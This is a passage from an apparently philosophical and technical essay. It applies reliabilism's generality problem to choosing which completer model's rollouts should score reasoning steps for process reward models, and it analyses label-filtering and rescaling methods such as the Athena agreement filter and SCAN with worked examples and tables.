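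Suppose some ban excludes both next tokens and seeds. The class is then one completer with fixed settings, continuing from one prefix, and its success rate is V, so each step would have exactly one correct value for each completer. Dutant and Olsson think this figure is the wrong one for justification even if it is unique. They imagine someone called Smith who calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. Her method is poor, but it usually gives the right answer when there are maples nearby. Neither "there are maples nearby" nor "there is DNA nearby of a kind found only in maples" refers to her success, so the rule puts her in a reliable class because of where she happens to be standing.

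An exact counterpart of the prime-factor problem is a completer that always answers "17" when asked for the smallest odd prime factor of a number of the form n^8 + 1. No smaller odd prime ever divides such a number, so the answer is right whenever 17 divides it, which is about 47% of the time. The completer's success rate is 1 on 2026^8 + 1 and 0 on 2019^8 + 1. The remainder when n is divided by 17 is fixed before the completer starts and is defined without reference to the outcome, so the rule sorts the problems by that remainder. The completer then counts as perfectly reliable on the first problem and perfectly unreliable on the second, although it reasons equally badly on both.

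Beebe also assumed that repeated division always leads to the same class, but Dutant and Olsson give a counterexample. In terms of rollouts, suppose continuations differ only in whether they use the fact about 16 and whether they recheck their arithmetic. Those that do at least one always succeed, and the rest always fail. A continuation that does both belongs to two classes, "uses the fact" and "rechecks". Both classes are homogeneous, neither contains the other, and no larger homogeneous class contains either.

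This objection is less damaging than the collapse, because the two classes must have the same success rate. If a continuation belongs to two homogeneous classes, each has the same rate as their overlap, and so the same rate as the other. A continuation can therefore have a unique value without having a unique class. The argument fails only if a ban on certain divisions also forbids the overlap.

### Kampa's amendment

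Kampa accepts that Dutant and Olsson refuted Beebe's rule but thinks they gave up on statistical solutions too soon. He adds a condition to the second stage, so that a subclass counts only if its problem, procedure or architecture is narrower than that of the class containing it. Suppose a type has five members, three of which produced true beliefs. Beebe's rule splits them into a group of three with a rate of 1 and a group of two with a rate of 0. If all five share a problem, procedure and architecture, Kampa's rule keeps them in one class with a rate of 0.6.

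This rule seems to suit rollouts. A different seed doesn't change the problem, the method or the model, so it wouldn't affect the class. Continuations that follow the same method would stay in the same class, whether they succeed or fail.

However, Kampa's treatment of surroundings raises a difficulty for this reading. Suppose Smith sees a duck on a sunny day and Jones sees one on a foggy day. Smith's belief is better justified, but they seem to have the same problem, procedure and architecture, so the new condition appears to put them in the same type. Kampa replies that inputs partly define a problem, and that sunshine and fog give the eye different inputs. By that standard, a different seed does make a different problem, because a sampling program produces a continuation from two inputs, a prefix and a seed. Each token the completer writes also becomes an input to the selection of the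 next token. Kampa could answer that only cognitively relevant inputs count, since he excludes dates and times on that ground, but the generality problem is largely the question of what is relevant.

"Procedure" can also be read in more than one way. Suppose two continuations test 17 and then 97, and the second gets the last remainder wrong. If both used the same procedure and one carried it out badly, they belong to one type with an intermediate success rate. If the procedure includes each calculation as the completer performed it, they belong to different types, with success rates of 1 and 0.

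Kampa also considers whether a description of the problem, procedure and architecture could be so detailed that it fits only one episode. He answers that two people could in principle share even the most detailed such type, so relevant types are always repeatable. For completers, repeatability isn't enough, because a researcher can rerun one prefix with one seed repeatedly and the success rate will still be 1 or 0.

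In *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (*Episteme*, 2019), Tolly argues that Kampa's proposal is no better than Beebe's. On one interpretation, Kampa's proposal types processes far too narrowly, and on another it leaves the implications of reliabilism unclear. The same problem arises with the seed. If the seed counts as an input, every type has a success rate of 1 or 0, and if the relevant inputs aren't specified, the rule doesn't select a type.

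Even on the most favourable reading, Kampa's rule gives a step a separate success rate for each method the completer might use next, not one correct value. A researcher could recover V by averaging these rates, weighting each by how often the completer uses that method. But the average describes a mixture of types, and Kampa's rule selects only individual types.

### What a trained reward model sorts by

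A process reward model has to score prefixes that nobody has sampled rollouts from. It learns from the labels of other prefixes and gives similar scores to prefixes with similar features. Roth and Tolbert write that training a statistical or machine-learning model amounts to finding groups of similar cases automatically, and that it doesn't avoid the reference class problem. In reliabilist terms, the reward model sorts each new step into a type according to the features it learned. This resembles Beebe's second stage with limited data, since the model separates prefixes when doing so improved its predictions in training and pools the rest.

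The features it learns may be poor. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black, as Franklin was, and few of the members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, and she ignored this much better clue than race.

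A reward model could make a similar mistake with the sentence "17 is a factor of this number", which is true of 2026^8 + 1 and false of 2019^8 + 1. If the model has learned to recognise the wording but can't do the division, it will treat the two cases as one. Suppose the weak completer almost always succeeds when the sentence is true, and succeeds 5% of the time when it is false. The average success rate over all numbers of the form n^8 + 1 is then about 0.5, and the model would give both statements roughly that score.

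Two reward models trained on the same completer's labels may also group prefixes differently and disagree about many steps. Roth and Tolbert show how to use the disagreement to correct them. Suppose two models score 10,000 prefixes and differ by more than 0.2 on 1,000 of them. On 600 of those, the first model gives the higher score, averaging 0.55 against the second model's 0.25. Whatever the true success rate on these 600, at least one model's average must be wrong by 0.15 or more. The researcher samples one continuation from each of the 600 prefixes, and 29% succeed. The first model's average is 0.26 too high, so the researcher lowers its scores on this group by that amount, which reduces its average squared error.

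The researcher then looks for another large group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a certain amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. For two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors, would bring them within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. They conclude that two models can't fit the data equally well and still disagree widely, because the cases where they disagree can be used to improve at least one of them.

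Roth and Tolbert don't claim to have solved the problem for individuals. The corrected models may still give an insurer different predictions about whether a particular customer will die within a year, and nobody can rerun that year to see which was closer. A prefix is easier, because the researcher can sample another thousand continuations from it and see which model was closer to V.

Both procedures require the models to predict the same thing, so neither can settle a disagreement between a reward model trained on the weak completer's labels and one trained on the strong completer's.

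## Taking the class from the reasoner, from ordinary classification or from a period of time

In the prime-factor problem, the weak completer does better from the casework than from the shortcut, and the strong completer does the opposite. Giving each step a single score therefore requires choosing a completer, and the statistical rules gave no convincing reason to prefer one. Other philosophers fix the type of a process by facts about the reasoner, or by how people ordinarily describe reasoning. They wrote about human beliefs, so applying their rules to completers takes some interpretation.

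### What the reasoner went on

Juan Comesaña's well-founded reliabilism, from 2006, classifies a process by the content of the belief and the evidence on which the believer based it. Smith's process type is believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of a visual experience of that sort. The type doesn't include the day of the week or her clean shoes, because she didn't base her belief on them.

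Comesaña supports the rule by arguing that rival theories also depend on basing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he adds that if evidentialists may take basing for granted, so may reliabilists. Matheson, in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, places this among several recent replies according to which critics have pressed the problem unfairly against reliabilists.

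For a written step, the evidence is presumably in the context of the model that wrote it, such as the problem, the earlier lines or the output of a tool. So the rule requires a score to use the step's actual context. A researcher who copies a model's unfinished reply into a user's message changes that context, and Tsui's experiments showed how much difference this can make. The rule less clearly requires a score to use the same model's weights, because a pair of content and evidence doesn't specify a reasoner. Two models that write the same claim from the same lines might therefore belong to the same type. The writer still matters, because only facts about the writer can determine which lines it used.

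Mathematics is a hard case for the rule. Among the weak completer's answers after the shortcut, "97, on the basis of these lines" is true every time and "353, on the basis of these lines" is false every time. Each answer therefore belongs to a pair with a success rate of 1 or 0, and no pair has the rate of 0.10. Broadening the content to "some answer to this question" restores the 0.10, but broadening Maya's second step to "the result of some subtraction" would likewise give 99 in 100. The evidence stays the same however broadly the content is described, so the basing relation doesn't determine which description to use.

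The main objection is that nobody has a settled account of basing, and Comesaña himself expects any attempt at one to face the generality problem again. It can be hard to say what a language model's answer is based on. The model may write "20 − 12 = 8" and then produce "4 dollars" from memory, so the answer only appears to be based on the subtraction.

Researchers can at least run a test on a model that they couldn't run on Smith. They can change the line to "20 − 12 = 6" and sample again. If the model still answers 4 without correcting the line, it probably didn't base its answer on the line. If it now answers 3, the answer depended on the line. But this dependence doesn't show that the model used the line as evidence, since the word "Wait" also changes what models write next and isn't evidence for anything. Distinguishing evidence from other influences requires the missing account of basing.

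### The reasoner's procedure and its confidence

Alston proposed that each belief-forming process belongs to something like a natural kind, which is more fundamental to it than its other types, just as being human is more fundamental to a person than weighing over ten pounds. Olsson explains in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011) that Alston chose the most specific kind that is psychologically realistic. Conee and Feldman replied that reliabilists had meant much broader types.

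In 2019, Jack Lyons gave what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as perhaps the fullest psychological version. His type is the complete algorithm of every psychological process that helped cause the belief, plus the values of its parameters. A parameter is a variable that affects the processing in a lawlike way. In vision, lighting is a parameter because it affects how quickly and accurately people see.

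This rule suits language models well because the weights and the sampling program specify the algorithm completely, and temperature is an obvious parameter. The rule therefore selects the writing policy at the settings it actually used and, like Beebe's architecture condition, excludes a mixture of weak and strong completers. It may also exclude the seed for a good reason. Unlike raising the temperature, changing the seed from 7 to 8 has no effects that someone can describe in general terms. However, a critic could say that the seed's effect on the continuation is lawlike too.

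Lyons's types are very narrow and are vague only about the input. Smith's type includes a retinal stimulus "of sort S". For a completer, the rule settles the weights and temperature but not the range of problems. If the sort is one exact prefix, the success rate is the step value, but if it is any prefix from a three-step word problem, the rate is an average over many problems.

Stephens, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical Perspective on the Generality Problem*, use a biological agent's background experience as well as its cognitive architecture to classify its reasoning. A language model's closest counterpart to background experience is its training. Two models with the same design but different training would then have different types, as they already do when typed by their weights.

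Miracchi (2017) classifies a process by how the agent forms its degree of confidence. A person may be surer of a maple seen close up than of one seen through fog, so this approach can separate the two cases without listing every feature of the scene. It is less clear what would count as a language model's confidence in a step. The model gives each possible next token a probability, but that measures how likely a wording is. If a true claim has ten equally natural phrasings, the model may give each a low probability. The model can also write "I am 90% sure", but it may have learned to write that regardless of its chance of being right.

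Whichever measure one chose, the confidence would belong to the policy that wrote the step. But the class would contain all the steps, across many problems, on which that policy formed its confidence in the same way. The success rate in this class would show how far to trust the policy's confidence, which differs from the success rate of continuations from one prefix.

### Everyday names for a process

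Conee and Feldman object that common sense offers too many types. When the man learned from his newspaper that he had won the lottery, the process he used could be classed as "reading a newspaper" or just as "reading". Olsson answers that people tend to settle on one description, citing research on categories that Eleanor Rosch began in the 1970s.

People shown a chair usually call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. In one of Rosch's studies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, 530 to 533 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Rosch explained this as a compromise between the economy of broad categories and the usefulness of narrow ones. We learn almost nothing about an object when it is called furniture. If it is called a chair, we learn that it has a seat and legs and that people can sit on it, and calling it a kitchen chair adds little.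 This middle level, called the basic level, is the broadest one at which people list a cluster of shared attributes.

Olsson applies the same rule to ways of forming beliefs. "Perceiving" implies little, but "seeing" implies that the object is near, that nothing opaque blocks the view, and that the process is reliable for most practical purposes. So he expects people to describe someone looking at a tree as seeing it, and to agree that this is reliable. He reads Conee and Feldman as predicting instead that, without a verbal hint, people would agree about who is justified but not about whose process is reliable. To test this, he suggests showing two groups about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs, and asking one group to judge justification and the other reliability.

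Martin Jönsson published three experiments along these lines in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two of them, participants watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and then named, in their own words, the process each character had used. They largely chose the same verbs, and Olsson reports that agreement reached 100% for some clips. Jönsson designed the experiments so that the order of the examples could not affect the results. In the third experiment, judgments of reliability correlated very strongly with judgments of justification and knowledge.

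These results are good evidence against the prediction that reliability judgments would scatter, but weaker evidence that Rosch's hierarchy explains the agreement. Jönsson (2015), in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, found that the verbs converge as basic-level nouns do but don't form neat hierarchies or carry large sets of features. The correlation is also between two kinds of judgment, so people could agree on both and still be wrong about how often the process succeeds. Olsson accepts that his account describes how people classify processes and gives no method for finding the correct type when they disagree.

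Another difficulty is Goldman's case of John, who recognises Susan although something blocks part of his view. Seeing is reliable, seeing with a blocked view is unreliable, and seeing with only her body blocked and her face visible is reliable. Under Olsson's amended rule, we check whether the narrowest proposed category is reliable, then choose the broadest category that gets the same answer. John's process counts as seeing if the obstruction is minor and as seeing with a blocked view if it is serious.

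A similar sequence arises for completers. Suppose language models in general factor numbers reliably, while the weak completer is unreliable overall but does well when the smallest factor is tiny. The smallest prime factor of 2018^2 + 1 is 5, so the amended rule classifies the weak completer's process on this number as "a language model factoring a number" and counts it as reliable. But that verdict depends entirely on the narrow category. The broad name, which comes from ordinary classification, is attached afterwards and doesn't affect whether the process counts as reliable.

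It is also unclear whether people have settled everyday types for the reasoning of language models. A researcher could repeat Jönsson's experiments with written solutions and ask how the model reached 97. Participants might well agree on "it calculated" or "it tried the primes in order". But a model that had memorised 97 could write out the same divisions, and participants would probably give the same answer. These verbs also don't distinguish the weak completer from the strong one, or one temperature from another. People would probably call Maya's second step "subtracting", which would make the faulty step the product of a reliable process.

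Olsson's standards for a philosophical definition may allow a more technical choice. He follows Rudolf Carnap, who held that a replacement for an everyday concept should be similar to it, exact, fruitful and simple. For example, zoologists replaced "fish" with a narrower concept that excludes whales and seals, because the narrower concept supports more general truths. If people have no settled way of classifying model reasoning, a definition has little everyday usage to preserve, and exactness is a reason to choose a type such as one policy with stated settings.

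### Many true descriptions of one system

Even an exact description requires a choice about what to include. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, writes that pretraining, filtering, training on human feedback, retrieval (placing documents from an outside source in the model's context), tools, prompts and institutional use allow a system's process to be described in many ways. He assesses what he calls an arrangement, a language model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, checkers or reviewers are active for a particular task.

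How people describe a system affects what they expect from it. If they say a medical system with retrieval "answers medical questions reliably", they may expect it to do well on questions that need a fresh measurement from the patient. Describing it as "answering from retrieved records" doesn't create that expectation. Reynolds proposes an experiment that gives a system retrieval and a measurement tool on two sets of questions. Retrieval should mainly help with questions that guidelines or records can answer, and the tool with those that need a current measurement.

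He judges a description by whether it predicts results on new combinations of tools and tasks, or helps people choose what to change. Researchers must fix the description from the system's history and design before they see the results. This would stop someone from trying several completers and then declaring the one with the most convenient labels to be the right type. It also gives a reason to score a step with the tools its writer had, since adding a code interpreter changes which later tasks the system can do.

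The proposal is untested on real systems. Reynolds makes predictions and checks his planned comparison on simulated data, but he says this check cannot establish the empirical claim. Prediction may also fail to select a single type. Reynolds requires researchers to declare the target and task first, so two researchers who declare different tasks could keep different descriptions that both predict well. That is acceptable for engineering, but a reliabilist needs to know which description determines whether a particular belief is justified.

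### Where the process begins

Even a complete description of the system leaves open where its process starts. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that one event usually completes several processes of different lengths. When he arrives at a friend's apartment in New York, he completes a walk from the subway, a trip from the airport, and a journey from Michigan. If he navigates streets well but often misses flights, the walk is reliable and the journey is not. He thinks the question of whether he arrived by a reliable process has no good answer until someone specifies the starting point.

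The weak completer reaches 97 in 20% of rollouts from the bare question, 40% of rollouts from the casework, and almost all rollouts from the end of a correct solution. A solution that goes through the casework and ends with 97 completes all three of these processes, so successive step values measure the reliability of shorter and shorter processes that lead to the same answer.

The same uncertainty applies to a process that ends at a step. Suppose that each step of a solution is true 99% of the time when all the earlier ones are true. The process that produces the last of fifty steps is then 99% reliable if it starts at the previous line, but the chance that a solution started from the question gets all fifty steps right is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

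Sometimes a better description of the last stage removes the conflict. Weatherson imagines hearing an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believing it, and deducing that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction seems reliable on its own, but the astrologer is not. Weatherson says the relevant type for the last stage is deducing something from a belief that an unreliable process produced.

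He thinks this solution fails for bootstrapping, in which someone uses a source to confirm its own reliability. A person reads a device that is in fact reliable, believes the reading, and infers that the device was accurate this time. Each stage looks reliable, but the person has checked the device only by trusting it. Hilary Kornblith calls the whole process unreliable, and Weatherson agrees. The final belief then comes from both a reliable short process and an unreliable long one, so reliabilism seems to imply that it is both justified and unjustified.

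A model could do the same with a factoring tool. It writes that the tool returned 97, then that 97 is the answer, then that the tool worked correctly. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the final claim is true in about 99% of continuations, so even the long process gets a high score. The process looks unreliable only when the class includes faulty tools, because the model would write that those worked correctly too. We therefore have to choose the range of cases as well as the starting point.

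### A policy that training keeps changing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate problem, Matthew Frise's temporality problem, which arises because a process can become more reliable over time. Weather forecasts, for example, are better than they were twenty years ago. To decide whether a belief based on a forecast is justified, we have to choose whether to count only forecasts from when the belief was formed, all forecasts up to then, or those from nearby years.

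Training can change a policy much faster. Suppose the step value after the shortcut is 0.10 in the first week of training, 0.30 in the second, 0.60 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, and the policy wrote the shortcut in the third week. The value is 0.60 for that week alone, 0.33 averaged over the weeks up to and including it, and 0.62 averaged over that week and its two neighbours. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the step passes depends on the period chosen.

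Process reliabilism evaluates a belief by the process that formed it, which is a reason to judge a step by the policy as it was when it wrote the step. Better forecasts today don't improve the basis of a belief that someone formed from a poor forecast twenty years ago. A label from the first week of training describes a reasoner that no longer exists, unless someone saved its weights. With saved weights, a researcher can sample from the same policy months later, which isn't possible with the weather forecasters of twenty years ago.

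A record of the model's weights may not be enough. Reynolds notes that a correction in an ordinary chat lasts only for that conversation, but a system can save notes that later conversations load, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights. The same model can also give different answers if the documents it retrieves are out of date. The record should therefore include memory and retrieved documents as well as the model's version. Everyday names are little help because people often use one product name through many updates.

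### The writing policy as the default

The rules based on the reasoner mostly support using the policy that wrote the step, with the weights, settings and context it had at the time. A simpler argument for this choice is that a process token must belong to the type it is assigned. The weak model's solution is one of the continuations that the weak model could produce. The strong model's success rate, however precisely measured, describes a different type, to which this episode doesn't belong.

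This argument rules out other completers but not broad types. The episode also belongs to the type "some language model continuing from this prefix", so something like Lyons's parameters must narrow the type to one policy. The default also settles only whose reliability to measure, not whether to sample continuations from the step or resample the step itself.

A practical advantage is that researchers can identify the writing policy before they see any scores, which leaves less room to choose a completer because it produces the desired result. If they record the policy's version, prompt and settings, others can repeat the measurement.

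A checker is more useful when it doesn't repeat the errors of the system it checks. Reynolds measures this by how often both make the same error when the checked system is wrong. This standard seems to favour a completer other than the writing policy, which may do badly by it. After Maya's faulty subtraction, seven of eight continuations kept the mistaken figure. This is a drawback if the completer is meant to correct the step, but if it is used to measure what the writer does next, repeating the writer's errors is part of an accurate result. An independent answer key can still show that the answers are wrong.

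The main problem is that the same sentence can count as good from one model and bad from another. The shortcut scores 0.10 when the weak model writes it and 0.95 when the strong one does. A reliabilist can accept that two people hold the same belief with different justification. Weatherson imagines learning from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is president. Someone who learned it from a serious newspaper would be better justified. Such a difference is harder to accept for the claim about 17, which is false whichever model writes it but scores 0.05 from the weak one and 0.90 from the strong one.

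It also creates a problem for process reward models that take only the text as input. If half the training solutions come from each model and each prefix is scored using the model that wrote it, identical prefixes have conflicting labels. A reward model that predicts the average gives the shortcut 0.525, which is wrong for both writers. Adding the writer's identity to the input would let the reward model separate the two cases, but that identity would also be needed for each new solution, and if a person wrote the solution, there would be no policy to sample from.

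## Comparing weak and strong completers

When two completers give the same step different scores, a reward model that receives only the text has to learn a score in between. Researchers have tried two remedies that use only success rates. One keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree, and the other rescales each completer's scores by how well it does on the whole problem. Both treat a label's dependence on the completer as an error to remove. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) at least makes this dependence explicit by defining the soft and hard labels as functions of the policy π that samples the continuations.

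### Keeping the labels that agree

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the task of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. An unfinished solution uses x² and y² for the squares and correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133. It then wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130, and concludes that x + y = 13 and x − y = 10.

A weak completer carries on from there, gets x = 23/2 and y = 3/2, and gives a wrong answer. A strong completer finds that x and y would not be whole numbers and goes back to the correct factor pairs of 133, which are 133 × 1 and 19 × 7. The second pair leads to 13² + 6² = 205, the right answer. Rollouts from the false step therefore fail with the weak completer and succeed with the strong one. A hard but correct step can produce the same results, because the weak completer may be unable to finish even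 from a good start.

Wang and colleagues reason that a step's correctness should not depend on which model finishes the solution, so they give each step a hard label from each completer and keep the step only if the two labels match. To test this, they took 50 problems from PRM800K, a large set of solutions with human-labelled steps, and drew eight continuations per step. Labels from the weak completer, Mistral-7B, matched the human labels 78.2% of the time, and those from the strong completer, Qwen2.5-72B, matched 83.4% of the time. When the two completers agreed, their label matched the human one 94.1% of the time.

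That last figure covers only the steps the filter kept. Wang and colleagues don't report how many it discarded, but one can work it out from the accuracies if both completers labelled the same steps and every label was either "correct" or "incorrect". Two completers that agree are then either both right or both wrong. If p and q are their separate accuracies and A is their accuracy where they agree, then

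share of steps kept = (p + q − 1) / (2A − 1)

For the pair above this is 0.616/0.882, or about 70%. The filter discarded roughly three steps in ten.

Wang and colleagues also tried other pairs by adding a second weak completer (Qwen2-7B) and a second strong one (Llama-3-70B). The second and third columns below show their accuracies, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Pair | Separate accuracy | Accuracy where they agree | Discarded | Both wrong |
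|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 30% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B | 78.2%, 84.7% | 93.8% | 28% | 4% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1%, 83.4% | 95.2% | 30% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B | 80.1%, 84.7% | 94.7% | 28% | 4% |
| The two weak completers | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 10% | 16% |
| The two strong completers | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 4% | 14% |

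The two weak completers are each wrong on about a fifth of the steps. Both are wrong on about 16% of steps, compared with the 4% or so expected if their errors were unrelated. The strong completers' errors overlap even more. A weak and a strong completer are both wrong about as rarely as they would be if their errors were unrelated. One would expect this if weak completers mostly reject good steps and strong ones mostly accept bad steps. The gain in accuracy comes from combining completers with opposite biases, and adding a second completer of the same kind helps little.

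### What the filter loses

Out of every 100 steps, the first pair labels about 66 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and leaves 30 unlabeled. The strong completer alone would label 83 correctly and 17 incorrectly. The filter removes the steps whose label depends on the choice of completer, much as Reichenbach would have drawn no conclusion about Alfred at the rodeo. It doesn't correct the labels of the steps it keeps.

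This trade-off can be worthwhile for training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on about 5,000 solutions and used each to pick the best of eight answers to questions about images. On the MathVista benchmark, a model trained on filtered labels reached 74.8%, compared with 73.6% for one trained on 5,000 randomly selected solutions. Training on 300,000 solutions with ordinary labels gave 75.5%, and the filtered set reached 75.2% when they also repeated the solutions that contained errors. Labelling the smaller set took 10 hours on eight processors instead of 20 days. But most of that time was saved by using a sixtieth of the data, since the random 5,000 scored only about one percentage point below the filtered set.

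The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. Wang and colleagues report that people marked 76% of the steps in PRM800K as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. Someone who called every step correct would be right 76% of the time, or 88% if neutral steps count as correct. The 50 sampled problems may have had a different mix, but an accuracy of about 80% for a single completer is little evidence that it can find the bad steps.

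With eight continuations, the strong completer is almost certain to succeed at least once from each of the three opening steps of the prime-factor problem, so it labels all three as positive. The filter then keeps a step only if the weak completer also succeeds at least once, which happens 57% of the time for the shortcut, 98% for the casework and 34% for the false claim. The filter therefore often discards the shortcut, although it is true. It never marks the false claim as wrong, and whenever it keeps the claim, it marks it as correct. With 64 continuations, it would keep the claim 96% of the time.

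The filter can also confuse a step's quality with the difficulty of the problem. If a problem is so hard that the weak completer never solves it from any step, all of its labels are negative. The filter then keeps only the steps from which the strong completer also fails, and they all count as wrong. A correct step in such a problem is therefore either discarded or mislabelled.

A very capable strong completer causes the opposite problem. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, it labelled more than 98% of steps as correct because it usually recovered from earlier mistakes. If it were paired with a weak completer, the filter could keep fewer than 2% of steps as wrong, whereas 21% of the step labels in the 5,000-solution training set were negative. The filter therefore needs a strong completer that finishes solutions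 well without repairing too many mistakes. Wang and colleagues call for further research on whether checking individual steps makes sense for models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Errors flagged too early and too late

*SCAN* studied the opposite biases behind the filter's success in more detail. It used ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. It tested four completers, two Llama models (with 3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen math models (with 1.5 and 7 billion). Each completer generated eight continuations from every step. The first step from which all eight failed counted as the completer's prediction of where the solution went wrong. If there was no such step, that counted as a prediction that the solution was correct.

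This guess is too early if all of the completer's continuations fail while the solution is still correct, and too late if the completer keeps succeeding after the real mistake. To see when each happens, the researchers also had every completer answer each question 16 times from scratch. They call a completer's success rate on a question its self-confidence, although this measures how often the completer is right, not how sure it is.

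Early flags were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. Late flags were concentrated on questions that the completer usually solved for the more capable Qwen model, but were spread more evenly for Llama. The study's explanation is that a strong completer repairs the first mistake and fails only after later mistakes accumulate. That fits the two-squares example, though the evidence is a correlation with success rates rather than a count of repairs in the continuations.

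The labelling rule makes both kinds of error more likely. A step counts as correct if even one of its eight continuations succeeds, so a completer that repairs a mistake in only one continuation out of four will still miss it 90% of the time. A completer can also flag an error that doesn't exist. Suppose a correct solution has five steps and the completer succeeds from each of them 30% of the time. All eight continuations from any one step will fail only about 6% of the time, but this will happen for at least one of the five steps about a quarter of the time, and the solution will then be marked wrong.

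On questions that a completer usually solved, its wrong guesses about where the mistake was tended to fall only slightly after it. Sampled labels therefore often locate an error roughly, which gives some support for treating a drop in success as a symptom of a mistake.

### Dividing by the starting success rate

*SCAN* uses these findings to correct the labels. If s is the completer's success rate on the whole question and V is the value of a step under the same completer, the corrected score is

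corrected score = min(V / s, 1)

A strong completer gives the same steps higher values than a weak one does. Dividing each value by s, the completer's success rate from the bare question, should put the values on a common scale. A step scores 1 if the completer succeeds at least as often after that step as from the bare question.

The correction applies only near a suspected mistake. The first step from which every continuation fails gets 0, the two steps before it get the corrected score, and earlier steps get an ordinary hard label. The margin allows for late flags, since the real mistake often comes just before the completer starts to fail. The method also leaves out questions that the completer rarely solves, which removes many early flags.

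The division requires a good estimate of s. With 16 attempts and a true rate of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.11, so an estimate of 0.14 would not be unusual. Dividing a step value of 0.10 by that estimate would give 0.71 instead of 0.40. For the training data, the researchers drew 64 or 128 answers per question and found that reward models trained with the more accurate estimates did better.

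On ProcessBench, the full procedure lowered the share of noisy data from 56.2% to 19.1% for the 8B Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the 7B Qwen model. Part of this improvement comes from discarding questions, as with Wang and colleagues' filter. More noise remained for Qwen, whose errors were concentrated on the well-solved questions that the procedure keeps.

Reward models trained on the corrected labels did better on average than those trained on human labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected labels, using 197,000 samples from three completers, scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, whose score combines accuracy on correct and faulty solutions. The same base model scored 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels and 28.9 when trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. Removing either the two-step margin or the division by s made the results worse. When the reward models chose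 the best of eight answers, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 70.1% with the corrected labels and 69.3% with the human labels, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote.

The average hides a weakness on hard problems, however. The model trained on corrected labels did better than the model trained on human labels on school and ordinary competition problems. But on OlympiadBench, the part of ProcessBench drawn from olympiad competitions, it recognised only 47.8% of correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, another difficult part, the figures were 53.1% and 86.3%. The model trained on corrected labels seems to have inherited something like the early flags, or at least to have learned to treat difficult reasoning as suspect.

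*SCAN* itself reports another problem. If a solution reaches the right answer by way of a mistake, continuations from it will usually succeed, and no rescaling will reveal the mistake. The procedure makes this worse by accepting correct-looking solutions to well-solved questions without sampling from their steps, which it does to save computation.

### Why the reversal survives

Dividing by s would work perfectly if every step value were the product of two numbers, one for how good the completer is at the question and one for how good the step is. Dividing by the first would leave the second, which would be the same for every completer. But then all completers would rank the steps in the same order.

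The weak and strong completers in the prime-factor problem do not. Suppose that they solve it from the bare question with probability 0.25 and 0.85. (The earlier figures of 0.20 and 0.92 lead to the same conclusion.) If all three opening steps fall where the correction applies, their scores are:

| Step | Weak, before | Weak, after | Strong, before | Strong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, shortcut | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1 |
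| b, casework | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| c, false claim | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 |

After correction, the casework still scores highest with the weak completer and lowest with the strong one. The corrected scores, like *GenPRM*'s ratios, keep each completer's original ranking of the steps, except that the cap at 1 can create ties. Any correction that applies one increasing function to all of a completer's scores on a question has the same limitation. Such corrections can remove a difference in overall ability, but these completers differ in the kind of skill they have.

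The cap also removes the difference between the strong completer's scores for the shortcut and the false claim. Before the correction, the shortcut scored slightly higher. Afterwards both get the maximum score, because the completer succeeds at least as often from either one as it does from the start.

Researchers also still have to choose how to mix completers after rescaling, although in this example rescaling makes the order less sensitive to the mixture. With the original scores, the shortcut overtakes the casework once the strong completer supplies more than 55% of the continuations. Rescaling raises that threshold to 77%, and it raises the threshold at which the false claim overtakes the casework from 64% to 82%.

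*SCAN* also recommends choosing a completer that matches the difficulty of the problem, as measured by the completer's starting success rate. This is a sensible rule, and a researcher can apply it before seeing any step scores. But in practice the method keeps questions with a high starting rate, which the study defines as 0.75 or above. By that standard the strong completer is the suitable one here, yet it gives the false claim a perfect score.

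One can also try to correct labels using the number of successful continuations. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* models the unknown success rate with a Beta(a, b) prior, which becomes Beta(a + k, b + N − k) after k successes in N continuations. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, one success in eight gives an expected rate of 0.2 and seven in eight give 0.8. Distrusting positive labels with few successes would be right for a lucky guess, but it would also mean doubting the shortcut when the weak completer succeeds from it once, and accepting the false claim when the strong completer succeeds from it seven times.

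### Six labels for each step in biology

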